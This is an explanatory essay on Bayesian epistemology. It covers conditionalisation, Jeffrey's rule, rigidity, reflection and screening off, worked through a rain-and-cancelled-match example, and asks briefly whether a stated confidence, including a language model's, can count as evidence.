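# Can a model's stated confidence count as evidence? Higher-order credences and conditionalisation

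## What are credences, partitions and conditionalisation?

Bayesian epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies how a person's degrees of belief should fit together at one time, and how they should change when she gets new evidence. The evidence is usually a fact about the outside world, such as a dark cloud or a test result, but she can also notice a fact about her own beliefs. If she finds that her confidence in rain has risen to 90%, she may ask whether this is evidence about the weather. The same question arises when somebody else reports 90%, or when a language model (a text-generating program, such as the one behind a chatbot) writes "90%" because a user asked how sure it is. The answer depends on the definitions below.

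### Credences and partitions

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, given as a number from 0 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes someone who is 80% confident that a possibility holds as having a credence of 0.8 in it. Most Bayesians think credences should obey the laws of probability: none is negative, the credences in a full list of mutually exclusive possibilities sum to 1, and the credence in a proposition is the sum of the credences in the possibilities that make it true.

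A common argument for this uses betting. Suppose that a credence of 0.75 in a proposition makes $75 an acceptable price for a ticket that pays $100 if the proposition is true. The encyclopedia describes an agent with a credence of 0.75 in a proposition and 0.30 in its negation, who will pay $75 for a ticket on the first and $30 for a ticket on the second. Exactly one ticket pays out, so she spends $105 to get $100 whatever happens. The link between credence and betting is not perfect, since a person who hates the anxiety of gambling may turn down a cheap ticket on something she firmly believes. Still, it explains how somebody can have a credence without putting a number on it, because the credence shows in what she is prepared to do.

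A partition is a set of propositions of which exactly one is true. The simplest kind has two members, a proposition and its negation. "No rain", "some rain but less than 5 mm" and "5 mm of rain or more" form a partition with three members.

**Example – the match.** On Friday evening a woman is thinking about a match on Saturday afternoon. Let E be "it rains tomorrow" and let A be "the match is cancelled". Her credence in rain, written P(E), is 0.5. She also has conditional credences, which are credences on the supposition that something is true. Supposing rain, her credence in cancellation is 0.8, written P(A|E) = 0.8. Supposing no rain, it is 0.1, written P(A|not-E) = 0.1. Her overall credence in cancellation is the average of the two, weighted by how likely she thinks each case is:

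P(A) = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.45.

The conditional credence P(A|E) is the unconditional credence P(A and E) divided by the unconditional credence P(E), as long as P(E) is not zero. Here P(A and E) is 0.4 and P(E) is 0.5, so P(A|E) is 0.8.

### Conditionalisation

Conditionalisation is the standard Bayesian rule for learning. A person who learns E and nothing more replaces each credence P(A) with P(A|E). If the woman learns for certain that it will rain, her credence in cancellation goes from 0.45 to 0.8. *Conditionalization*, a chapter for *The Blackwell Companion to Epistemology*, motivates the rule with the idea that learning should reflect earlier suppositions, so once she knows that it will rain, she should think what she thought before on the supposition of rain.

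To conditionalise on E, she first sets her credence to zero in every possibility that E excludes. She then multiplies her remaining credences by a common factor so that they again sum to 1. The factor is the same for each because evidence that is true in two possibilities gives her no reason by itself to favour one over the other. If she thought one of them four times as likely as the other, she should still think so.

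The rule applies only if there is some proposition that she has become certain of and that captures everything she learned. Richard Jeffrey, the philosopher who did most to develop an alternative, thought that people are seldom in this position. In his best-known case, a person sees a cloth by candlelight and becomes surer, but not certain, that it is green, so she has no proposition such as "the cloth is green" that she can now treat as settled. *Superconditioning* (2024) gives a similar case with a piece of furniture in a dimly lit room.

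In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, Jeffrey answers the objection that she did learn something for certain, namely how the cloth looked, and should conditionalise on that. He uses a case from Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell. A listener is about to hear a recording of a Shakespeare reading. She knows that the reader is either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud, and has a credence of about 0.5 in each. When she hears the voice, her credence in Gielgud rises to about 0.9. Definite features of the sound caused and justified the change, but she cannot describe them in a sentence that she fully believes, and she would not recognise the sentence if somebody else wrote it out. Jeffrey does not consider this a failing, because people recognise faces, handwriting and food in the same way and have good reason for the credences they end up with. As he puts it, "the senses are not telegraph lines" that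 deliver observation sentences.

This shows that a rule for ordinary people needs to cover cases in which they cannot say what they heard, even if such a sentence exists. Jeffrey accepts that being able to say it is useful.

### Jeffrey's rule and its condition

Jeffrey's rule, or Jeffrey conditionalisation, starts from a partition on which experience has changed the person's credences, and carries the change to everything else. Write P for her old credences, P' for her new ones, and E1, E2 and so on for the members of the partition. Then

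P'(A) = sum of P(A|Ei) × P'(Ei), over all members Ei.

At breakfast on Saturday, the woman glances at the sky and her credence in rain goes from 0.5 to 0.9. She has not become certain of anything that bears on the match. The rule gives

P'(A) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73.

The table sets this beside her Friday credences, and beside those she would have had if she had learned E for certain.

| Possibility | Friday evening | If she learns E for certain | After the glance |
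|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, match cancelled | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Rain, match played | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| No rain, match cancelled | 0.05 | 0 | 0.01 |
| No rain, match played | 0.45 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Credence in cancellation | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

Conditionalisation is the special case in which one member of the partition gets a new credence of 1. The glance multiplies the credence in each rain possibility by 1.8 and in each dry one by 0.2, so the proportions within each pair stay the same.

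The rule depends on those proportions staying fixed. This condition is called rigidity, and it means that credences conditional on the members of the partition do not change in the update, so P'(A|Ei) = P(A|Ei) for every Ei. By the laws of probability, P'(A) is the sum of P'(A|Ei) × P'(Ei) over the partition. Rigidity lets us replace the new conditional credences in that sum with the old ones, which gives the rule. Jeffrey insists that the rule has no other justification, so nothing supports it when rigidity fails.

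It can easily fail. Suppose the clouds at breakfast are thunderclouds, and the organisers are much stricter about lightning than about drizzle. The glance then raises the woman's credence in rain to 0.9 and her credence in cancellation given rain from, say, 0.8 to 0.95. Her new credence in cancellation should be 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.865, but Jeffrey's rule on the partition of rain and no rain gives 0.73, because it keeps the old conditional credence of 0.8. *Fine-Grained Evidence* (Yablo 2026) argues that plain conditionalisation has a version of the same weakness. Somebody who learns that E is true may also change her mind about how E came to be true, and the paper proposes a rule that allows both changes at once.

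One remedy is to use a finer partition, such as thunderstorm, other rain and no rain. It should be fine enough for rigidity to hold but coarse enough to save work. If the partition separates every possibility the person can distinguish, rigidity holds automatically, because each member already settles whether A is true. But then she has to set a new credence for every possibility directly, which for Jeffrey is "simply to start over from scratch".

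Jeffrey explains in *Decision* that he borrowed the word "rigidity" from engineering, where a designer may treat rods and wheels as perfectly rigid although real ones bend. He expected the rigidity of credences, too, to hold only approximately. Zhao and Osherson, in *Updating beliefs in light of uncertain evidence*, tested the condition by asking people for probability estimates in the candlelight case, and then in two more scenarios, one where unchanged conditional credences seem justified and one where they do not. The answers roughly agreed with Jeffrey's principle.

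It also matters where the change began. The initial partition is the one on which experience first changes the credences. In the example it is rain and no rain, and the credence in cancellation changes only as a consequence. Suppose somebody instead started from the 0.73 and applied the rule to the partition of cancelled and not cancelled. On Friday the woman's credence in rain was 0.40/0.45, or about 0.89, given cancellation, and 0.10/0.55, or about 0.18, given no cancellation. The rule would return a credence in rain of about 0.70, but her actual credence is 0.9. The calculation goes wrong because the glance changed those two conditional credences. They had to change because her credence in rain moved while her credences in cancellation given the weather stayed fixed.

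The initial partition depends on what a person already knows as well as on her experience. *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning* points out that a look at a tablecloth in uncertain light may directly change her views about its colour if she knows about the lighting. If she already knows that the cloth is green, the same look may change only her views about the lighting.

### Propositions about credences

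A higher-order proposition is a proposition about somebody's credence, such as "My credence in E at breakfast tomorrow will be 0.9." On Friday evening the woman can be unsure whether this is true, because she does not know what the sky will look like. She can bet on it, perhaps with a friend who will ask her at breakfast what odds she would accept on rain. She may even be unsure of a credence she has now, and Jeffrey saw no reason to deny that a person could be unaware of her own partial beliefs.

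Some theorists found it odd to assign probabilities to statements about probabilities. The computer scientist Judea Pearl sets out their worries in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?* (online 2013). Probabilities traditionally belong to propositions that a test could verify, but observing the weather can't verify "the probability of rain is 0.9", because it shows only whether it rained. Pearl answers that such a statement reports the outcome of the mental procedure by which the person assessed the proposition. That outcome is an event like any other, except that it is private.

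He then has to explain how a person can be uncertain of such an outcome. Following the statistician Bruno de Finetti, he says that her assessment depends on other facts she does not yet know. Take a coin made in the basement of a dishonest gambler. Somebody might give a probability of 0.8 that it is fair, 0.1 that it is loaded with a 0.6 chance of heads, and 0.1 that it is loaded with a 0.4 chance of heads. Her credence in heads is 0.5, the same as for a coin from her pocket. But she expects that news about the gambler's coin could move her credence to 0.6 or 0.4, and she expects no such news about the coin from her pocket. The model she used to get 0.5 already contains this information.

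In *Higher Order Probabilities*, Kyburg (1987) makes the stronger claim that one can always replace higher-order probabilities with the marginal distributions of a joint distribution. A joint distribution gives a probability to every combination of the values of two variables, and summing over one variable gives the marginal distribution of the other. In the table above, the probabilities of the four possibilities on Friday evening form a joint distribution for weather and match, and the 0.45 for cancellation belongs to the marginal distribution for the match.

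His argument begins with a person who is unsure which of several probability functions P1, P2 and so on is the correct one. Her second-order probability, which he writes PP, says how likely each of them is to be correct. Her ordinary probability for a state of the world w must then equal the average of the candidates' values:

P(w) = sum of PP(Pi) × Pi(w).

If it did not, a clever bettor could exploit the difference. When she makes a decision, she weighs each outcome by PP(Pi) × Pi(w), which is the probability of the pair made up of the candidate function Pi and the state of the world w. A single distribution over these pairs is therefore enough for her decision. Kyburg says the same holds when the two levels differ in kind, for instance when the Pi are the long-run frequencies of a loaded die and PP is a degree of belief about the loading. He concludes that second-order probabilities add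 nothing conceptually, although he allows in the body of the paper that separating the levels may sometimes save computation.

This removes the need for a special theory of higher-order probability but keeps higher-order propositions, since each pair contains one. *The Random Conditional Distribution for Higher-Order Probabilistic Inference* (2019) interprets Kyburg and Pearl as holding that higher-order probabilities exist but derive entirely from the original model.

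Kyburg also concedes that many joint distributions share the same marginals, so looking only at the marginals may lose information. A person who wonders whether her own credence is evidence needs that information. Suppose that on Friday the woman thinks her breakfast credence in rain is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1, and her present credence in rain is 0.5. More than one joint distribution fits these marginals. In one, "breakfast credence 0.9, and rain" has a probability of 0.45 and "breakfast credence 0.9, and no rain" has a probability of 0.05. The probability of rain given a breakfast credence of 0.9 is then 0.9, as the principle of reflection requires. In another, all four combinations have a probability of 0.25, so the probability of rain given a breakfast credence of 0.9 is still 0.5. This distribution might suit a woman who knows that her morning opinions follow her mood. Her average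 future credence is 0.5 in both cases, so Kyburg's averaging condition does not distinguish them.

His paper obscures this by giving the probability of a pair as PP(Pi) × P(w). That would make Pi and w independent, so no higher-order proposition could be evidence about the world. His decision formula requires Pi(w) instead of P(w).

### What "confidence" can mean

In everyday speech, "confidence" may refer to a credence, to a report of a credence, or to how often the speaker is right. Suppose a weather forecaster has a credence of 0.9 in rain but tells her listeners 70%, because they complained after her last false alarm. Over the past year, it has rained on 80 of the 100 days for which she announced 70%. Any one of these three numbers could change while the other two stayed the same.

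The rules above govern only the first of them. They are rules of coherence, which say how her credences should fit together and how a change in one should spread to the others. Following them does not guarantee that she is often right, because she may have started from badly mistaken credences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records a complaint of this sort from frequentist statisticians, who want Bayesians to consider reliability, meaning a low objective chance of error, as well as coherence. To find out how reliable the forecaster is, a listener has to compare her past announcements with the weather that followed.

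## When is learning one's own new credence a case of conditionalisation?

After the woman in the match example glances at the sky on Saturday, no sentence about the clouds that she fully believes captures what she saw. She may still fully believe a proposition about herself, R, which says "my credence in rain is now 0.9." The proposal is that she treats R as what she has learned and replaces each Friday credence P(A) with P(A|R). Conditionalising on a proposition that states one's own new credences is called second-order conditionalisation. For this idea, the philosopher Skyrms (2006), in *Diachronic Coherence and Radical Probabilism*, cites his own *Higher Order Degrees of Belief* (1980) and the statistician I. J. Good's *The Weight of Evidence Provided from an Uncertain Testimony or from an Uncertain Event* (1981).

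Jeffrey has a general test for whether a change of credences is a case of conditionalisation on some proposition. The person must now be certain of the proposition, and her credences conditional on it must be the same after the change as before. Suppose the woman is certain of R at breakfast. Her new credence in rain given R is then simply her new credence in rain, which is 0.9, so her Friday credence in rain given R must have been 0.9 as well. In general, if R is the proposition that her later credence in E is x, then

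P(E|R) = x.

This is the principle of reflection. If her probability for rain given R was anything other than 0.9 on Friday, she cannot have reached 0.9 by conditionalising on R.

She may also fail the other half of the test, because people can be unsure of their own credences. The arguments for second-order conditionalisation assume that a person's later self has full introspective access to her beliefs, an assumption Simon Huttegger calls "luminosity" in *Superconditioning*.

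### From reflection to Jeffrey's rule

Reflection fixes only her credence in rain. To get from R to a credence in cancellation, she also needs the partition to screen off R from A, which means that, given any member of the partition, R makes no difference to the probability of A. If she knew whether it would rain, also learning her breakfast opinion about rain would then not change her credence in cancellation. That is plausible if the organisers decide by looking at the pitch, without consulting her.

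The derivation takes three lines:

1. P(A|R) = P(A|E and R) × P(E|R) + P(A|not-E and R) × P(not-E|R)
2. P(A|R) = P(A|E and R) × x + P(A|not-E and R) × (1 − x)
3. P(A|R) = P(A|E) × x + P(A|not-E) × (1 − x)

Line 1 follows from the laws of probability. Line 2 uses reflection to replace P(E|R) with x. Line 3 uses screening off to drop R from the two conditional credences. The result is Jeffrey's rule for the partition {E, not-E}. The steps are the same for a larger partition, except that R must specify the new credence in every member.

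In the match example, suppose that on Friday the woman thinks her breakfast credence in rain is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1. Her other Friday credences are as before, and both reflection and screening off hold. Her credences are then as follows.

| Possibility | Breakfast credence in rain is 0.9 | Breakfast credence in rain is 0.1 | Friday total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, match cancelled | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
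| Rain, match played | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| No rain, match cancelled | 0.005 | 0.045 | 0.05 |
| No rain, match played | 0.045 | 0.405 | 0.45 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

To condition on R, she drops the column for 0.1 and doubles the entries in the column for 0.9 so that they sum to 1. Her credence in cancellation becomes 2 × (0.36 + 0.005) = 0.73, the same as under Jeffrey's rule. If the sky is clear and her credence in rain falls to 0.1, both methods give 0.17.

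For the woman whose morning opinions follow her mood, R doesn't change the probability of rain, so conditioning on R leaves her credence in cancellation at 0.45. Jeffrey's rule still gives 0.73, because it starts from her new credence of 0.9 in rain.

### The converse

Reflection and screening off are also necessary for the two rules to agree everywhere. Suppose they agree on every proposition in an algebra, a set of propositions closed under "and", "or" and "not". If the algebra contains A and E, it therefore also contains "A and E".

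Jeffrey's rule gives E a new credence of x, and second-order conditionalisation gives it P(E|R), where R is the proposition that one's new credence in E is x. The rules agree only if P(E|R) = x, which is the reflection principle.

Next take "A and E". Jeffrey's rule gives it x × P(A|E), because "A and E" has probability zero given not-E. Second-order conditionalisation gives it P(A|E and R) × P(E|R), which equals x × P(A|E and R). If these two values are equal and x is not zero, then P(A|E and R) = P(A|E). The same argument with "A and not-E" shows that P(A|not-E and R) = P(A|not-E), as long as x is not 1. So the partition screens off R from A.

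It would not be enough for the rules to agree on A alone. Suppose the woman's credence in cancellation is 0.81 given rain and R, and 0.01 given no rain and R. Screening off fails in both cases, since the credences without R are 0.8 and 0.1. Yet both rules give her a credence of 0.73 in cancellation, because 0.81 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.1 equals 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1. They disagree about "cancelled and no rain", which gets 0.001 using the credences given R and 0.01 using those without R.

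The algebra also has to leave out R. In the table, R has a probability of 0.9 given rain and 0.1 given no rain. If the woman applies Jeffrey's rule to R, using the partition of rain and no rain, her new credence in R is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. She would have a credence of 0.9 in rain but be only 82% sure that she has that credence. Conditioning on R instead gives her a credence of 1 in R. The rules differ here because the weather cannot screen off R from R itself.

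Park (2011), in *Updating Higher Order Credences by Conditionalization*, argues for second-order conditionalisation on grounds of this kind. He holds that Jeffrey's rule conflicts with reflection when a person updates her higher-order credences, and that it can lead her into a Moorean absurdity, like asserting that it is raining and adding that one does not believe it. (The English abstract ends by preferring Jeffrey's rule, but both of its arguments and the Korean abstract favour second-order conditionalisation.) A defender of Jeffrey's rule can reply that the woman used too coarse a partition. If each member of her partition combines a state of the weather with a breakfast credence, she can give R a new credence of 1 directly.

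### Why reflection is thought to bind

Logicians often call the same principle Miller's principle. *The Relationship Between Knowledge, Belief, and Certainty* (Halpern 2013) cites Miller (1966) and Skyrms (1980) for it.

The principle is easiest to accept when the lower-order probability is an objective chance. Frisch and Haddawy (2013), in *Probability as a Modal Operator*, give the example of a bag of two double-headed coins, three fair coins and five double-tailed coins. Somebody draws a coin at random and tosses it. The probability that the coin is fair is 0.3, and the probability that it is fair and lands heads is 0.15. So the probability of heads, given that the chance of heads is 0.5, is 0.15/0.3 = 0.5.

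A person's own future credence is different, because many things could produce it. Frisch and Haddawy think that Miller's principle is justified for credences only if they change through learning. They rank it as the strongest of three constraints on higher-order probability. The weakest requires a minimal kind of self-knowledge, namely that if a person is certain that her credence has a particular value, it does have that value. Kyburg's averaging condition falls between the two. They object that his method of combining the two levels needs Miller's principle, which the averaging condition does not imply.

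The statistician Michael Goldstein (1983) and the philosopher Bas van Fraassen (1984) used betting arguments to support reflection as a requirement of rationality. Fuchs and Schack (2018), in *Bayesian Conditioning, the Reflection Principle, and Quantum Decoherence*, introduce the argument with an investor who buys 500 shares at $20 and sells them the next day at $18. He has lost $1000, but he has done nothing irrational if he changed his mind about the market overnight. Paying $20 would have been foolish, though, if he was already certain that he would consider $18 a fair price the next day.

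The full argument covers people who are unsure of their future credences. It needs a side bet, so that the person loses even if she never forms the credence in question.

**Example – three bets on rain.** Suppose that on Friday the woman thinks R is as likely as not, but gives rain a probability of only 0.7 on the supposition of R. She will regard each of the following deals as fair at the time she makes it:

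- On Friday, she sells a ticket for $70 that pays $100 if R is true and it rains. She refunds the $70 if R is false.
- On Friday, she buys a ticket for $5 that pays $10 if R is true.
- On Saturday morning, if R is true, she buys a ticket for $90 that pays $100 if it rains.

If R is true, she has sold a bet on rain for $70 and bought the same bet back for $90. She loses $20 whatever the weather and gains $5 on the side bet, so she is $15 down overall. If R is false, she refunds the $70 and loses the $5 she paid for the side bet. She could have worked out on Friday that she would lose in either case. If her Friday credence in rain given R were higher than 0.9, a bettor could reverse the two deals on rain and she would still lose either way.

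Goldstein's own condition applies the averaging condition to a person's future credences, so her present credence in E must equal the weighted average of the credences she may have later. This condition follows from reflection but is weaker, because the mood-driven woman satisfies it but violates reflection.

Skyrms derives reflection from a more general result about markets, which at first involves no probabilities. Suppose that apples will cost either $1 or $2 tomorrow, and oranges will cost $1 in both cases. Today apples cost $1 and oranges cost $3. A trader can sell an orange she does not yet own, buy two apples and keep the remaining dollar. Tomorrow she has to deliver an orange, which she can get for at most one apple. She makes a sure profit because today's prices do not fit with any of tomorrow's possible prices.

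Nobody can make a sure profit if and only if today's prices lie in the convex cone spanned by tomorrow's possible prices. This means that today's price list is a sum of tomorrow's possible lists, each multiplied by some non-negative number.

Skyrms then replaces the fruit with tickets that pay out if some proposition is true. A ticket's price measures a degree of belief, so today's credences must lie in the span of tomorrow's possible credences. He applies this to a pair of tickets. In the woman's case, one pays $100 if R is true, and the other pays $100 if R is true and it rains. At breakfast, either R is false and both tickets are worthless, or R is true and the first is worth $100 and the second $90. The second price is always nine-tenths of the first, so it must be nine-tenths of the first on Friday too. Therefore P(R and rain)/P(R) = 0.9, which is reflection.

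If she gives rain a probability of 0.7 conditional on R, she prices the ticket on R at $50 and the ticket on "R and rain" at $35. A friend can buy the $35 ticket from her and sell her nine-tenths of a $50 ticket for $45, which leaves him $10 ahead on Friday. At breakfast his ticket is worth what he owes her, whether or not R is true.

Frisch and Haddawy report that Isaac Levi showed in 1986 that the betting arguments for reflection are invalid. Skyrms, in *Coherence*, warns against using "the spectre of the cunning bettor" to frighten people into obeying the laws of probability, since a rational person need not act as if she always faced one. A better reading of the argument is that the woman's Friday prices are inconsistent with the prices she expects to accept in the morning. But this inconsistency counts against her Friday prices only if she has some respect for the morning ones. If she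 expects to wake up in an unreasonable mood, she would do better to refuse all bets in the morning than to change her mind on Friday about rain.

Huttegger reports that reflection also follows if a person expects learning to make her credences more accurate, if she expects it to lead to better decisions, or if her plans for changing her credences are coherent over time. He regards all three as plausible conditions on genuine learning. On this view, reflection applies to the woman to the extent that she sees her breakfast credence as the result of learning something. She has no reason to accept it for a credence she expects to get by forgetting or being misled.

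### Conditioning on tomorrow's credences

Jeffrey's position, which he called radical probabilism, allows for all kinds of learning and does not require a person's new credences to come from conditionalising on some fact about the world. Skyrms accepts this. There may be a first-order proposition for each set of credences that she might have tomorrow, such as "the clouds are dark" for one set and "the clouds are light" for another, but there need not be.

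He then points out that once a person has credences about her future credences, coherence does require her to conditionalise, on propositions about what her credences will be tomorrow. The argument with two tickets shows why. Let Q be the proposition that specifies the woman's breakfast credences in every first-order proposition, including her credence in cancellation. For any such proposition A, compare a ticket on Q with a ticket on "Q and A". If Q is false, both are worthless at breakfast. If Q is true, the price of the second divided by the price of the first is her breakfast credence in A. This ratio must be the same on Friday, so her Friday credence P(A|Q) equals her breakfast credence in A. Whatever her breakfast credences turn out to be, they equal her Friday credences conditional on the proposition that she would have them.

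This argument does not require screening off, because Q covers her credence in cancellation as well as her credence in rain, while R covers only the latter. Her credence in rain could be 0.9 both on a morning of thunderclouds and on a morning of plain grey cloud, even if her credence in cancellation differed between the two. R would be true on both mornings. Jeffrey's rule gives the right answer only if there is no such difference, that is, only if the weather screens off R.

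Fuchs and Schack seem to disagree with Skyrms, since they argue that coherence does not require anyone to conditionalise. They describe a physicist who measures the polarisation of 4000 photons and records each result as a zero or a one. He starts by assuming that the order of the results does not matter. Zeros and ones come out about equally often, so if he conditionalises on the data, he should bet at close to even odds on the next digit. Then he notices that his string is identical to the first 4000 binary digits of pi, and his credence that the next digit will continue the pattern becomes 0.99. Fuchs and Schack do not think this makes him incoherent.

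The two positions are compatible. Fuchs and Schack show that if a person is certain in advance what credence she will adopt on learning D, this credence must equal her present credence given D. The physicist had no such plan, because he had never thought about pi. Their argument for reflection likewise covers only future credences to which a person gives positive probability beforehand. So Skyrms's requirement holds for changes that a person has foreseen as possible, and has little bearing on a morning when the woman looks out of the window and sees something that had never occurred to her.

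Skyrms also has an argument for Jeffrey's rule that makes no use of R. Suppose that by Saturday afternoon the woman will have learned whether it rains and nothing else that bears on the match. Her afternoon credences will then be either 1 in rain and 0.8 in cancellation, or 0 in rain and 0.1 in cancellation. Her breakfast credences must lie in the span of these two possibilities. If we plot credence in cancellation against credence in rain, this means that they lie on the straight line between the two points. At a credence of 0.9 in rain, the line gives 0.73 for cancellation. (Skyrms uses conditional credences of 0.9 and 0.2 in his own diagram.)

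Skyrms uses the term "sufficiency of the partition" for the assumption that she gets information only about rain before the afternoon. He agrees with Jeffrey that there is no coherence argument for the rule without this assumption. He adds that ordinary conditionalisation has the same limitation, because it assumes that a person learns only that the proposition in question is true.

Following Jeffrey's rule does not guarantee coherence either. Suppose the woman has a credence of 0.5 in rain on Friday and is certain that her breakfast credence will be either 0.9 or 0.6. In either case, she can keep her credences in cancellation given the weather fixed, as the rule requires. But no weighted average of 0.9 and 0.6 is as low as 0.5, so she violates Goldstein's condition and therefore reflection. Jeffrey's rule determines how a new credence in rain changes her other credences, but it does not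 limit which new credences she may expect to have.

### R as a stand-in for the evidence

The listener in Jeffrey's example cannot describe what she heard, but she can report a new credence of 0.9 that the reader is Gielgud. Her credence that the reader loved the actress Vivien Leigh is high conditional on his being Olivier and low conditional on his being Gielgud, and the recording changes neither conditional credence. If reflection and screening off hold, she can conditionalise on the proposition that she has this new credence, and her credence that the reader loved Leigh will fall just as Jeffrey's rule says it should.

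Huttegger accepts that a proposition such as "My new probability for A is 3/4" can serve as a surrogate for a learning experience that a person cannot put into words. He cautions that it describes the effect of the experience on her beliefs, not the information that caused that effect. We therefore cannot use a model that contains such propositions from the start to settle whether any proposition describes what she learned. Huttegger developed his framework partly to address that question.

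He notes that the two kinds of proposition are true in the same possible worlds, though they have different philosophical interpretations. This is so if each experience leads to its own set of new credences, but it need not be so for R, which concerns only her credence in rain. Dark clouds, a radio forecast and a gloomy mood could each bring the woman's credence in rain to 0.9, and R would be true each time. If she can tell these apart at breakfast, she has learned more than R, and conditionalisation requires her to use everything she has learned.

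Whether R is evidence of rain, and how strong it is, therefore depends on her Friday credence in rain given R, which in turn depends on what she thought might bring her to 0.9. R is strong evidence of rain if she expected to look at the sky, but no evidence if she expected only to wake up in some mood or other.

### Is conditioning on R circular?

R cannot be true until the woman's credence in rain is 0.9, so it may seem circular for her to conditionalise on R, as if she were using her confidence to support itself.

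Conditioning on R does not help her judge whether it will rain, because it gives a credence of 0.9 in rain, which she already has. She got that credence from glancing at the sky, by a process she may not be able to explain. Huttegger calls this "black box learning", a term he takes from Skyrms. Jeffrey's rule also takes the 0.9 as given and does not justify it. If somebody asks the woman why she expects rain, she should cite the clouds as her reason.

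Her credence in cancellation is different. R can be true before she has given the match any thought. P(A|R) depends only on the credences she had on Friday, which give 0.73. She can calculate this number without already knowing it, so the calculation is not circular.

The objection has more force against Q, the proposition that gives all of her breakfast credences. Q includes her credence in cancellation, so she has to settle that credence before Q can be true, and she cannot use conditioning on Q to decide what to think about the match. On Friday, she can still use the equation between her breakfast credences and her Friday credences given Q to check whether her present credences fit with those she expects to have. Fuchs and Schack understand reflection in this way. They quote the statistician Glenn Shafer, who says that such principles concern what a person believes about how her beliefs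 will change, not how she should or will change them. They add that reflection provides no method for repairing credences that violate it.

The woman could also mistakenly count R as evidence twice. On Friday she thought R was nine times as probable if it rained as if it did not (0.9 against 0.1), so the likelihood ratio of R is 9. Her Friday odds on rain were 1 to 1, and multiplying them by 9 gives odds of 9 to 1, or a credence of 0.9. Suppose that at breakfast she notices her new confidence, remembers that it is nine times as probable if it rains, and multiplies her odds by 9 again. She would get odds of 81 to 1, or a credence of about 0.99, without having looked at the sky again. The likelihood ratio of 9 applies only to her Friday odds. By breakfast she is already certain of R, and conditionalising on a proposition one is already certain of changes nothing.

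## What does screening off require of the initial partition?

Conditioning on R gives the same result as Jeffrey's rule only if the initial partition screens off R from everything else the woman wants to reason about. In full, the condition is

P(A|Ei and R) = P(A|Ei)

for every member Ei of the partition that R leaves open, and for every proposition A in question. To check it on Friday, she can imagine that somebody tells her truthfully whether it will rain. If she would still want to know her breakfast credence before judging A, then rain and no rain do not screen off R.

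If R makes no difference to the probability of A once the weather is given, the laws of probability ensure that A makes no difference to the probability of R either. In that case, someone who knows that it rained would learn nothing about what the woman thought at breakfast from hearing that the match was cancelled.

In *Coherence*, Skyrms calls the condition "sufficiency" and states it only for first-order propositions, meaning those that are not about credences. He pairs it with reflection because screening off ensures that conditioning on R changes her first-order credences as Jeffrey's rule describes, while reflection ensures that the rule starts from the credence in rain specified in R. Suppose that screening off holds but that on Friday her probability for rain given R is only 0.7. Conditioning on R then gives cancellation a probability of 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.59. Jeffrey's rule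 gives the same answer if it starts from 0.7, but her breakfast credence is 0.9.

### How it differs from rigidity

Rigidity is easy to confuse with screening off because both require certain conditional credences to be equal. Screening off concerns two credences that she has on Friday, so she can check it in advance. Rigidity requires, for instance, that her credence in cancellation given rain be the same at breakfast as it was on Friday, so she has to wait until breakfast to check it.

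If she learns only R and conditionalises on it, the two conditions are equivalent. Her new credence in cancellation given rain is then her old credence in cancellation given rain and R. This equals her old credence given rain alone exactly when screening off holds.

Otherwise, rigidity and screening off can each hold without the other. Suppose she thought on Friday that R mattered to the match even given rain, but at breakfast she follows Jeffrey's rule out of habit. Screening off fails, but rigidity holds because the rule keeps her conditional credences fixed. Or suppose that screening off held on Friday, but at breakfast she also notices that the river has flooded the pitch. Her credence in cancellation given rain goes up, so rigidity fails.

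Screening off may also hold only on average. Suppose two kinds of morning would bring her credence in rain to 0.9, one with thunderclouds and one with plain grey cloud. She thinks them equally likely whether or not it then rains. Given rain, her credence in cancellation is 0.95 after thunderclouds and 0.65 after grey cloud. Given no rain, it is 0.1 after either. R is true on both kinds of morning, so P(A|E and R) is the average, 0.8, which is the same as P(A|E).

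The weather therefore screens off R, and both rules give her a credence of 0.73 in cancellation. But her credence should be 0.865 if she sees thunderclouds and 0.595 if she sees grey cloud. So screening off guarantees that the two rules agree, but she can rely on the result only if R includes everything she learned that bears on the match.

### Sufficiency

The term "sufficiency" comes from statistics. A summary of data is sufficient for a question if, given the summary, the rest of the data makes no difference to the answer. If somebody tosses a coin 100 times to estimate its bias, the number of heads is usually sufficient, and the order of the results adds nothing.

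For the connection with Jeffrey's rule, Skyrms cites Diaconis and Zabell's 1982 article *Updating Subjective Probability*. Here the summary is the true member of the partition, and the question is which of two probability functions applies, the old or the new. The partition is sufficient for the pair if both functions give the same probabilities conditional on each member, which is the rigidity condition.

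To see why it counts as sufficiency, imagine that a computer picks one of the four combinations of weather and match at random. It uses either the woman's Friday credences or her breakfast credences as the probabilities, and a friend has to guess which set it used. If he hears that the computer picked a rainy combination, he should lean towards the breakfast credences, because rain has a probability of 0.9 in those and 0.5 in the Friday credences. If he then hears that the match was cancelled, he should not change his mind, since cancellation has a probability of 0.8 given rain in both sets.

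Skyrms's condition on R concerns only the agent's Friday probability function, so it is not quite the same condition. The two are the same if she gets her breakfast credences by conditioning on R.

*Coherence* uses a story about a jellybean to present Skyrms's argument for Jeffrey's rule without R, which the previous section applied to the match. A bookie posts odds on the bean's colour and flavour. He looks at the bean in dim light and posts new odds. Somebody then announces the true colour, and he posts odds a third time. Skyrms represents the bookie's strategy as a list of permitted sequences, each consisting of his first credences, his credences in dim light, the announced colour and his final credences.

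This needs some guarantee that the bookie only looked at the bean in the dim light and did not taste it. Skyrms therefore requires the final credences to depend only on the first credences and the announced colour. Suppose the bookie starts with a credence of 0.8 in liquorice given that the bean is black. His strategy satisfies the requirement if, on hearing that the bean is black, he ends up at 0.8 whatever his opinion was in the dim light. If he ends up at 0.95 after some dim looks and at 0.8 after others, he was using more than the colour, perhaps the smell.

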